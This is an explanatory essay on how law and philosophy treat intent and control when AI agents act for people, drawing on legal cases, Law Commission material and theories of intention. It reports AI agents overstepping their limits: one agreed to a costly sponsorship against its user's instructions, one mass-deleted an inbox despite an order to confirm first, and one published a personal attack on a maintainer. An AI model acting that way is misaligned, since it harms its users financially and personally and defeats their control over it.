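# Intent and Control in AI Agents, Humans and Combined Human-AI Systems

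## AI agents, human-AI systems and why the law asks about intent and control

Intent is the aim with which someone or something acts. Control is the ability to make events match an aim, even as circumstances change. Courts use both concepts to decide who has committed a crime, who is party to a contract and who must pay for harm. The law developed them for humans and later extended them to companies. AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. They now send messages, spend money and delete files for the people who use them. This raises the questions of whether such a system can intend or control anything, and how the law should treat what people and AI systems do together.

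### A sponsorship agreed overnight

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept that night, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he would like to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed, against Heyneman's original instructions, that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend. The New York Times reported the case, and The Star's *AI agents* (2026) carries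 the full text.

It is unclear whether anyone intended the commitment. Heyneman wanted a speaking slot or some meetings, and learned of the sponsorship when he woke. The businessman presumably meant to sell a sponsorship and had reason to think that somebody meant to buy it. The agent agreed to the payment as a step towards getting the speaking slot. It intended the commitment if working towards a goal is enough for intent, but this is much less clear if intent requires a mind. The people who built the agent may never have thought about Davos.

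It is no easier to say who was in control when the agent agreed. Heyneman was asleep and could not steer the negotiation, but he had started it and left it to run, and the agent chose the messages. Andrew Lee, the founder of Shortwave, which makes the agent, Tasklet, told the New York Times that a user can let a bot draft any number of emails while preventing it from sending one unchecked. On that view, control was available the evening before to whoever could have put such a check in place.

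Lee also said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that problems of this sort can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. If Heyneman set a clear limit and the agent crossed it, his intent was clear but control over the agent failed. If his instructions conflicted, the agent had to choose between his aims, and it is less clear that the result went against them. Neither article quotes the prompt, so the published facts don't show which of these happened.

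### AI agents and the parties around them

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains AI agents with the example of a person who tells one to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, such as choosing a place and finding a room within the budget, and then carries them out. It books flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes, and it might negotiate the room price with an AI agent run by the hotel. An ordinary chatbot only produces text. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a study of liability for harm that agents cause, explains the difference in terms of causal chains. A user reads the email a chatbot drafts and decides whether to send it, whereas an agent told to book the cheapest flight may compare airlines, enter the payment details and buy the ticket without further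 human input.

This autonomy is partial. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) describes how the user sets the overall objective and constraints, and the agent works out the execution, partly by chance. Two researchers who ask the same agent about the efficacy of climate policy might receive different reports, one built on econometric models and the other on political feasibility, because the agent happened to find different journals. The agent also reacts to its own earlier outputs, and the user reacts to the agent. An instruction to an agent therefore determines much less than an instruction to a calculator, and the user has neither asked for nor ruled out much of what the agent will do.

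By October 2026 these systems had spread well beyond enthusiasts. Meta's agent app, Muse, had passed five million downloads, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, and OpenAI had launched a rival, Dots. Reports of agents exceeding their instructions have also spread, though they vary in quality. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* relays an Axios report that large American banks are finding agents in customers' accounts that seem to do more than the customers asked, but adds that the reports do not establish any financial losses. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* mentions an agent that lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval, but this account comes from another agent's disclosure to a reporter.

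An AI agent's developer builds it, its deployer puts it into service, and its user instructs it. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. Heyneman was both user and principal. An employee who tells an agent to order office supplies is only the user, since the agent acts for the employer. Shortwave was the developer of Tasklet and also its deployer, because it offered Tasklet to customers.

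The chain is often longer than this. The Law Commission lists data collection, model training, further training for a particular task, design of the surrounding software, testing, release and later monitoring, and a different company may handle each. In its example, a healthcare provider uses an AI system for diagnosis. The provider can stop using the system at any moment but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have had a significant influence on how the system behaves. Asking which of them was "in control" of a wrong diagnosis combines the question of who had power over the system's use with the question of who had power over its design, and these were different organisations.

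### Three arrangements

In the simplest division of work between people and AI systems, a person uses the system as a tool, one step at a time. Each input, such as a search query, produces one limited output, and the person decides what to do with it. Yao notes that ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings already cover this kind of use.

A delegated task is different because the person lets the agent choose the means. In Yao's formula, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The Davos request was a delegation. A person can also delegate only part of a task. The reviewer in the Hindustan Times article had Dots cancel some subscriptions but insisted on pressing the unsubscribe button personally. Dots found the right pages and waited, so the reviewer kept control of the only step with lasting consequences.

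A person and an AI system can also jointly control a single movement or decision. A driver and a lane-keeping system turn the same steering wheel, and the car's path depends on both at every moment. A doctor may reach a diagnosis by weighing a scan against a program's assessment of it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that contributions can become so entangled that nobody can say afterwards which part came from the human and which from the machine. Their argument is about creative work, where it is plausible. It applies less well to steering, since sensors can record the force each side applied. Theories of joint action address whether the driver and the system act *together*, as two people do when they carry a table.

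A single episode can move from one arrangement to another, or stop fitting any of them. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The operator had reportedly given the agent wide latitude to find bugs, answer comments and write blog posts, and did not review this post. Yao interprets the episode as delegation followed by "autonomous drift", in which the agent follows a course no longer grounded in what the user wanted. Yao proposes that courts distinguish drift from a badly executed task by checking the agent's action log for a chain of subgoals that connects the user's objective to the harmful step. By this test, the Davos sponsorship probably counts as delegation because it was a means to the speaking slot, even though nobody had authorised it.

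### Why crime, contract and tort ask about intent and control

Most crimes have two parts, an act (or a failure to act) and a mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Someone who walks off with a stranger's umbrella by mistake makes the same movements as a thief, but the two differ in what they believed and were trying to do. The Law Commission gives the example of perjury, for which the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not believe it was true. The mental element has grades, from purpose through knowledge to recklessness, and the grade can determine which offence a person has committed, or whether they have committed one at all.

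An AI agent can carry out the act that an offence requires without any person having the required state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company that leaves all its communication with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more agreements, so it writes and sends them without any employee reading them first. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to enter into certain agreements. For the company to have known, English law generally requires a human being whose state of mind can count as the company's, and no human being knew the statements were false. To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show that someone was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it, which will be hard if the system had done well in testing and the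 risk seemed remote. If the prosecution can prove neither, there is no criminal liability, even though the false statements drew investors into agreements.

Contract law also depends on intent, which English courts judge mostly by whether a party's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to think that the party was agreeing. Private reservations do not count. Heyneman's surprise the next morning would therefore not settle a dispute about the 24,000 francs. A court would ask whether he had authorised the agent to commit him to such a sum, or had let it appear that he had. Yao thinks a general request for a speaking slot or meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. That seems right as a reading of what Heyneman asked for, but it does not address how things appeared to the businessman, who saw only the messages.

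Tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, often does not require intent. A driver who carelessly injures someone is liable even without meaning to hurt them. Control matters a great deal, though, because it affects who could have prevented the harm. The Law Commission lists the ability to control or prevent harm as a factor in whether one party owes another a duty of care. Under the common law's control test, a person who directs how a worker does the work is an employer and is liable for the worker's torts. People who specify only the result are generally not liable, because the worker is then an independent contractor.

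Yao applies this test to AI agents. Someone who asks for a speaking slot but doesn't choose how the agent gets it resembles the client of a contractor, so liability should move towards the developer or deployer that let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a victim can't sue an AI agent as they could a human contractor. Releasing the client from liability is tolerable because the contractor can still be made to pay, so Yao has to put the developer in the contractor's place to get the same result. Yao also reports that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

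### Legal status and attribution

It is easy to confuse two questions about AI agents, legal status and attribution. An entity has legal status if it has rights and duties of its own, so that it can own property, sue or stand trial. Attribution means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a given person or company for a legal purpose. A company, for example, has legal status, but it can do and know things only because rules attribute to it what certain people do and know.

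AI agents have no legal status in English law, but their conduct can still have legal effect. In the example of the investors, the Law Commission is willing to assume that the company "made" the statements its system sent. The act is attributed to the company, and the only difficulty is finding a state of mind to go with it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reasons in the same way about civil liability in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Statement starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among people and companies, which English law can generally do without a new regime. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more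 a system can do without human input, the likelier its developer is to be liable for harm it causes autonomously. However, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports this limit and notes that the Statement is not law, although judges have adopted earlier ones. It also notes that the Statement deals with non-deliberate harms, which means that the cases where intent matters most fall outside it.

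Parliament could give AI systems legal personality, an option the Law Commission raises as "perhaps radical" but does not propose. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* lists filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability among the reasons in favour. These two aims are in tension, because an AI system with legal personality but no money would shield its developer and leave the victim with nobody worth suing, unless the law also required the system to hold assets or insurance.

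A gap in liability is not always a defect in the law. The Law Commission describes a domestic robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of tests without harming anyone. Some harm of this kind was foreseeable, but if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and there may be no one who is liable in negligence. The same is true of many accidents that people cause.

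### What kind of thing intent and control are

Ontology is the philosophical study of what kinds of things exist. (In computing, the word also means a structured vocabulary for data.) One ontological question about intent is whether an intention is a state inside an agent, such as a plan it has settled on, or a pattern in its conduct that an observer can identify. Control seems more like a relation, a power that one thing has over another, and it can exist without being exercised. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has some control of the car even when not pressing it.

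Another question is what can have intent and control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in the sense that it corrects for an open window, but few people would say it intends the room to be warm. AI agents are harder to classify. Mukherjee and Chang say they have a functional agency that resembles human behaviour, but not conscious intention. Whether functional agency is enough for intent depends on which account of intent is correct.

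The law may find intent and control as facts or construct them by rule. A jury deciding whether the accused meant to kill is looking for a fact about that person that existed before the trial. When a court holds that a company knew of a defect because its director knew, it applies a rule that attributes the director's actual knowledge to the company. A legislature could similarly make a deployer answer for a sponsorship its AI agent bought as though the deployer had meant to buy it, without deciding whether software has a mind. It could not so easily punish the agent itself, because punishment expresses blame, and blame seems to require something that can understand what it did.

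Yao proposes that courts in tort cases study the log of the interaction instead of anyone's mind, arguing that it is futile to look into the user's head or into a neural network. That may work for compensation, but a criminal court cannot adopt the proposal in full, because the prosecution often has to prove the user's state of mind, and the log can only be evidence of it.

Intent and control can also each be present without the other. A poor marksman who fires at a distant enemy intends to kill him, but the wind and his own unsteady hand determine where the bullet goes. If it hits, he has done what he intended without controlling the outcome. A pianist who practises at night has complete control over the noise in the flat next door, since she can play more softly or stop, but she does not intend to wake the baby there and may not know there is one.

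The marksman's situation also arises with AI agents. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. She had stated her intent clearly, but she could not make the agent comply until she reached that computer.

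## What intent means in law

In everyday speech, "intended" can mean that someone wanted a result, planned it or merely foresaw it. Criminal lawyers separate these states of mind because the difference can decide whether a death is murder. The clearest definitions are in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have drawn on. The section sets out four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

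### One act, four grades of fault

Suppose a builder clearing a roof tips rubble over the edge and kills a man on the pavement below. The same movements can amount to different crimes, depending on the builder's state of mind.

He kills *purposely* if the man's death is his "conscious object". For example, he may have a grudge and have waited for the man to walk past. He doesn't have to expect to succeed. *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, published by Oxford University Press for law students, gives an example under English law in which Peter tries to kill Olive with a plan he thinks is unlikely to work. Peter intends to kill her because killing her is his aim.

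The builder kills *knowingly* if he only wants to get rid of the rubble but sees the man sitting directly below and is aware that the load is practically certain to kill him. This is true even if the builder would be glad for the man to survive.

He kills *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, he knows that people use the pavement but tips the load without looking. Ignoring the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die takes a substantial but justified risk.

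He kills *negligently* if he doesn't notice a risk he should have noticed, and his failure to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Recklessness requires that he be aware of the risk. If he had closed the pavement and posted a lookout, and the man slipped past both, he would probably not be at fault.

Under the Code, a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is usually manslaughter, and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so the builder can be convicted of an offence that requires recklessness even if he acted on purpose. If the definition of an offence doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

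Suppose the builder hears voices below and avoids looking over the edge so that he can say he didn't know anyone was there. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. A builder who realises that there are very probably people below therefore knows it in law, even if he never looks. If he sincerely believes the voices come from a radio, he doesn't know, even if that belief is foolish.

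### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

English lawyers classify intent differently. A person has *direct intent* if he acts in order to bring about a result, either as an end or as a means to something else. He has *oblique intent* if he foresees the result as virtually certain but does not aim at it.

People can agree about everything in a person's mind and still disagree about whether that person "intended" to kill, because legal definitions of the word differ. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a campaigner for children's rights who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She is practically certain that the night guard will die, though she would prefer not to hurt him. Under the Model Penal Code, she kills the guard knowingly but not intentionally, because "intentionally" there means purposely. An English jury could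 find that she intended the death. A model code from the U.S. Institute of Peace defines "intentionally" to cover both purpose and knowledge.

The English test comes from the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that Woollin had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords substituted manslaughter, because awareness of a substantial risk is recklessness. Where a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, jurors may find intent only if they are sure that death or serious injury was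 a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

This test is demanding. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, accepted that under it a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team might not be guilty of murder, since the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. He thought a conviction for manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence, was enough.

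It is less clear whether foresight of a virtual certainty is intent or only evidence of it. The direction permits jurors to find intent but does not require them to. Lord Steyn nevertheless said its effect was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", and he changed "infer" in the older direction to "find". A commentary on the case, also titled *Woollin*, had interpreted the earlier law as treating foresight as evidence of intent, except where the defendant foresaw the result as inevitable. If foresight is only evidence, the jury is looking for something further in the defendant's mind, whereas on Lord Steyn's view judges have widened the meaning of "intent".

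Some offences also require an *ulterior intent*, a further aim beyond the act itself. In English law, a person commits one form of burglary by entering a building as a trespasser, intending to steal, seriously injure someone or do unlawful damage inside. The offence is complete on entry, even if the person takes nothing. Someone who climbs in through a window only to get out of the rain is a trespasser but not a burglar, even if their movements look the same as a burglar's.

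Burglars often have conditional plans, such as stealing only if there is cash in the house. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. A man who breaks in to take a painting only if it turns out to be his own would probably fall under this exception, because he has no plan to take anyone else's property.

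### Tort and contract

American tort law also extends intent beyond purpose. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a Supreme Court of Washington case, five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a lawn chair just before Ruth Garratt sat down. She fell, broke her hip and sued him for battery, the intentional infliction of harmful contact. The trial judge dismissed the claim, accepting that Brian had moved the chair to sit in it himself, had no wish to hurt her or play a prank, and had tried to push the chair back under her.

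The Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back for a finding on whether Brian knew "with substantial certainty" that Garratt would try to sit where the chair had been. If he did, he had the necessary intent. What mattered was what Brian actually knew, not what a sensible person would have known. Awareness of even a very grave risk would not have been enough for intent, though it might have made him negligent or reckless.

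Contract law depends much less on anyone's private state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, W. O. Lucy offered A. H. Zehmer $50,000 for his farm while the two were drinking whiskey in Zehmer's restaurant. Zehmer wrote out an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later claimed he had been bluffing to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke.

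The judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking, since the two men had discussed the deal for about forty minutes and he had redrafted the document at Lucy's request. But they held that he had to sell even if he had been, because Lucy had reasonably taken him seriously. In their view, the law "imputes" to people whatever intention a reasonable listener would take from what they said and did. This rule doesn't apply when the other party knows that the speaker means something else, so Zehmer would probably have kept his farm if Lucy had overheard the whisper.

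### Is legal intent a fact about a mind?

Cases like Zehmer's have led some scholars to doubt that legal intent is about minds at all. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that it is a tool for assigning legal consequences. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In contract, judges look at what people said and did. Someone can therefore owe performance of an agreement that he never privately meant to make.
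2. In criminal cases, nobody can observe intent directly, so juries infer it from the defendant's conduct and the circumstances.
3. Courts sometimes impute intent or knowledge to people who lacked it, and to companies, which have no minds. Wilful blindness is one example. Another is transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and hits another counts as having intended to hit the second.
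4. Intent means different things in different fields because it does different jobs. It separates binding promises from other talk in contract, allocates blame in criminal law, and in tort marks out conduct that justifies wider liability.
5. Legal intent is therefore not a report on a mind. When judges treat conduct as intentional, they are deciding that the legal consequences are justified.

If this is right, showing that an AI agent lacked a mind would not settle whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional. Gervais and Nay would attribute the agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it rather than punish the agent, because they think punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame. They concede that criminal law is a harder case for their view than contract law.

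The inference of intent from conduct is the weakest support for their conclusion. A doctor infers an infection from a fever and a blood test, but the infection is still a fact about the patient. Likewise, a defendant's intent can be a fact about him even when it is inferred from his purchases and messages.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) counts against treating intent as a construct in serious crimes, though Gervais and Nay cite it to show that courts infer intent from circumstances. Morissette, a scrap collector, went hunting on an Air Force practice range in Michigan and found heaps of spent bomb casings, some of which had been rusting for years. He took three tons of them in broad daylight and sold them for $84. When he was charged with stealing government property, he said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge refused to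 let his lawyer argue this to the jury, ruling that the act itself raised a presumption of criminal intent.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that when a crime requires intent, the jury must decide, as a question of fact and on all the relevant evidence, whether the defendant had that intent. The judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes it from a single act. Morissette's conduct was not in dispute. The jury had to decide what he believed when he took the casings, and the openness of his conduct was evidence of that.

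A defender of the functional view could point out that requiring a guilty mind also has a function, which is to confine punishment to people who deserve blame. That function explains why courts ask about the defendant's state of mind, but the state of mind is still what they are trying to establish. Similarly, a maths exam measures whether a pupil can do maths, even when universities use the results to allocate places.

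*Morissette* also discusses crimes that require no intent. American courts had convicted a tavern keeper of selling liquor to a man he did not know was a habitual drunkard, and milk sellers who did not know their milk was adulterated. The Supreme Court called such crimes "public welfare offenses" and noted that their penalties are commonly small and do little damage to a person's reputation. Legislators who want convictions without proof of a guilty mind can therefore leave intent out of the offence instead of pretending that it was present.

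English law once used a constructed form of intent for murder. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car and killed him. The House of Lords deemed the driver to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. After severe criticism, Parliament reversed the rule in 1967. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn later treated it as settled that the mental element of murder concerns what was actually in the defendant's mind.

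The examples of imputation give Gervais and Nay mixed support. Someone who shoots at one person and hits another did intend to hit somebody, and the law only treats that intent as applying to the person who was hit. The wilfully blind builder is aware that there are probably people below. A company's knowledge usually starts from something a person actually knew. *Constructive knowledge* supports them better, because it treats a person as knowing what he merely ought to have known.

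Gervais and Nay suggest that if a company deploying an opaque AI system could have tested how it behaves under stress but declined to, a court may infer that the company had the required knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code's rule, failing to test would not be enough, because someone whose state of mind counts as the company's would have to be aware of a high probability that the system behaves in the harmful way. A manager who has seen warning signs and cancels the tests to avoid confirming them might meet this requirement, but one who never thought of the danger is at most negligent.

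The differences between fields show that "intent" has several legal meanings, but those meanings may still refer to a state of mind. Gervais and Nay write that substantial certainty "blurs the line between intent and risk creation". Yet the judges in *Garratt* kept that line, holding that knowledge of even a very grave risk falls short of intent. The functional account is more convincing about where the law sets the threshold for intent. Lord Steyn defended the virtual certainty test partly because it was simple and had caused no practical difficulties for twelve years, and he accepted that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout criminal law. Policy helped to set the threshold, but whether Woollin had crossed it still depended on his state of mind.

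### How much of the argument survives

Nearly all of contract law's test for intent can be applied to AI agents. A court can decide whether a message expressed agreement without asking what its sender privately meant or whether the sender had a mind. It may still need to find out what the recipient knew, because an exception can apply when the recipient knew that the sender meant something different. It must also decide whose agreement the message expressed, which is a question of attribution.

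Substitutes for intent play a smaller role in tort law. Negligence does not require intent, so it needs no substitute. Battery still requires purpose or actual knowledge. Gervais and Nay argue that deliberate design can substitute for an intent to injure, as when a company builds a chatbot to maximise the time people spend on it and the chatbot does so by exploiting lonely users. But the designers do intend to hold users' attention, and the company's liability can depend on whether the resulting harm was foreseeable, rather than on whether the designers or the chatbot intended it.

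In criminal law, the functional account helps to explain why some offences require intent and others do not, but it does not remove the mental element from the offences that have one. The Model Penal Code defines purpose as a "conscious object", knowledge as awareness and recklessness as conscious disregard. Juries infer these states from conduct, but the definitions still require them. To find that an AI agent itself had acted purposely under the Code, a court would first have to decide whether the agent can have a conscious object. A legislature could spare courts that question only by writing a different definition.

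## What an intention is, and whether an AI agent can have one

The meaning of the Model Penal Code's phrase "conscious object" depends on what an aim is and what can have one. Philosophers have argued about these questions since the 1950s, and many now ask them about language models, the text-predicting systems that run most current AI agents. They disagree about whether AI agents can have intentions largely because they disagree about what an intention is.

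### Three uses of a word

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from three uses of the word, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises. One is the intention to act later. If Maria decides on Monday to paint her kitchen on Saturday, she has that intention from Monday, even if she never paints it. Another is the further intention with which someone acts, as when Maria drags the fridge from the wall in order to paint behind it. The ulterior intent that burglary requires is a further intention of this kind. The last use describes an action as intentional. Maria moves the fridge intentionally, even if she unintentionally scratches the floor in the process.

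An intention is different from a desire. Maria might want to spend Saturday painting the kitchen and also want to spend it at the seaside, but she can't sensibly intend both. She can also intend to paint without wanting to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of exercise, which people often intend to do without wanting to. A goal is an outcome that someone is trying to reach or would like to reach. Maria may have had the goal of a brighter kitchen for years before she decided to do anything about it.

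Foreseeing an effect is also different from intending it, as the contrast between direct and oblique intent showed. Maria knows the paint fumes will annoy her neighbour, but if the paint turned out to be odourless, she wouldn't look for another way to annoy him.

*Intentionality* is a much broader notion than intention. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) follows the philosopher John Searle in defining it as the feature of mental states by which they are about something. Both beliefs and intentions have it. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put beer there. Both states are about beer and the fridge, but the belief is meant to match how things are, while the intention leads the person to change them.

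### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman

Anscombe thought that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for the person's reason for acting, applies to it. A man sawing a plank can answer "Why are you sawing that plank?" But if he doesn't know that the plank belongs to Smith, he will reject the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" by saying he didn't know he was. He is therefore intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves and working it out.

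Donald Davidson asked what makes something the reason *for which* a person acted. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as wanting the room lit, and a belief, such as that flipping the switch will light it. But someone can have a reason and not act on it. Maria might visit her aunt out of kindness even though she also hopes for an inheritance. According to Davidson, the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to go.

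Davidson later saw that being caused by a reason isn't enough to make an action intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he doesn't let go intentionally. The reason must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

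Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) focuses on intentions about the future. People have little time to think, so they settle some questions in advance. Once Maria has decided to paint on Saturday, she stops weighing what to do that day. On Bratman's account, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes it, she filters later options through the commitment she has already made. The decision also gives her new problems to solve, such as which paint to buy, and she checks whether her efforts are working. She can still change her mind if she breaks her wrist, but if she reconsidered every few minutes, she would not have decided anything.

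### A thermostat, a trial-and-error learner and an agent with a plan

A thermostat fails all three tests. It has no reason to give in answer to "Why?", no desire and belief that jointly cause it to switch on the heating, and no choice to settle ahead of time. This doesn't rule out other machines passing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency through seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, pursuit of goals, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none, but a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room has several.

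A *model-free reinforcement learner* is a harder case. It learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward, without learning how its actions change the world. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to turn left at a certain pillar because doing so led to rewards for delivering parcels. Once training ends, it only looks up the action for each situation.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such a system can have intent. They use a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends to bring about a result if they want the result, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. The robot's reward could stand in for the desire, but it is harder to find a stand-in for the belief. At most, the robot stores an estimate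 that turning left at the pillar leads to high reward, and that estimate contains no information about parcels. If someone built a wall across the left-hand aisle, the robot would still turn left whenever its sensors registered the same situation.

Ashton and Franklin compare the learning robot to a person acting from habit. They cite Davidson's remark that people can act intentionally without deliberating, and Markus Schlosser's argument that a habitual action is intentional if it is guided by an intention the person could become conscious of. But Schlosser also requires that the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but at some point chose to learn to drive. The robot has no such history, so the comparison isn't enough to show that it acts intentionally. Bratman's account fits the robot even less well, because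 the robot never commits to a later action.

Suppose a shop owner asks a language-model agent to find out why customers can't pay on her website and fix it. The agent writes a plan in a file: reproduce the error, find the faulty code, repair it, test the repair. It then discovers that the fault lies with the card company, so it crosses out the repair and drafts a message to the company instead.

The agent can answer Anscombe's question. Asked why it is reading the payment records, it might reply that it is looking for a failed transaction. But that reply may not show the kind of knowledge she had in mind. If the agent produces it by rereading its own log, the agent is like a man who watches a film of himself and guesses what he was doing.

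For Davidson, the question is whether something like a desire and a belief causes what the agent does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the desire. It describes a signal inside a coding model that specified the model's next sub-task before the model began writing the code for it. When the researchers copied the signal into a program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same sub-task in that language. The signal therefore helped to cause the behaviour, and it specified what to do rather than which symbols to write.

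The shop agent fits Bratman's account best, because its plan rules out other actions, raises further problems to solve and changes only when the agent learns something relevant. It is less certain that the agent persists in its goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that a language model doesn't carry its goal forward from word to word, but repeatedly rereads the task and its own progress to work out what remains. This alone need not rule out intention, since a man who checks his shopping list at every shelf still intends to buy milk between checks. But he would also look for milk elsewhere if the shelf were empty, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet obstacles.

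### Does intention require consciousness?

Some philosophers would say that to intend something is to be aware of aiming at it, or at least to be able to become aware of it. On this view, if nothing in an AI agent is aware of anything, the agent intends nothing, however well it plans.

The weaker version of the first premise is more plausible, since people do many things intentionally without attending to them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly holds that speakers may be unable to put the intentions behind their speech into words, but that these intentions are not completely inaccessible to consciousness in the way that digestion is.

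But human examples can't establish even the weaker version. They show that people can usually become aware of their intentions, but not whether that awareness is part of intending or only accompanies it in humans. Williams and his interviewer separate how a mental state feels from what it does. An intention to drink coffee may come with a felt pull towards the mug, but it also makes reaching for the mug more likely and suppresses competing actions. An unconscious system could have a state with these effects. The two sides disagree about whether that state would be an intention.

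The premise that AI agents aren't conscious is also hard to establish, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. An agent's own statements don't help much, since it learned to talk from human writing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) uses the term "deictic laundering" for inferring from a generated "I" that a subject exists. The "I" may refer to a model, a service or a session even if no one is having experiences.

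### Is the meaning borrowed?

Searle's objection concerns what an AI system's internal states are about. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man produces correct Chinese sentences without understanding any of them. Applied to intention, the argument runs:

1. An intention to fix a payment page must be about a payment page.
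2. A computer program handles symbols according to rules, without regard to what they mean. They are about payment pages only because people use them that way, just as "milk" on a shopping list means milk because people read it so. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*.
3. A system whose states have only derived intentionality has no intentions of its own.
4. So an AI agent has no intentions of its own.

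The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply more directly to the second premise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model developed these internal states in training because they helped it to predict moves; the researchers hadn't assigned them a meaning.

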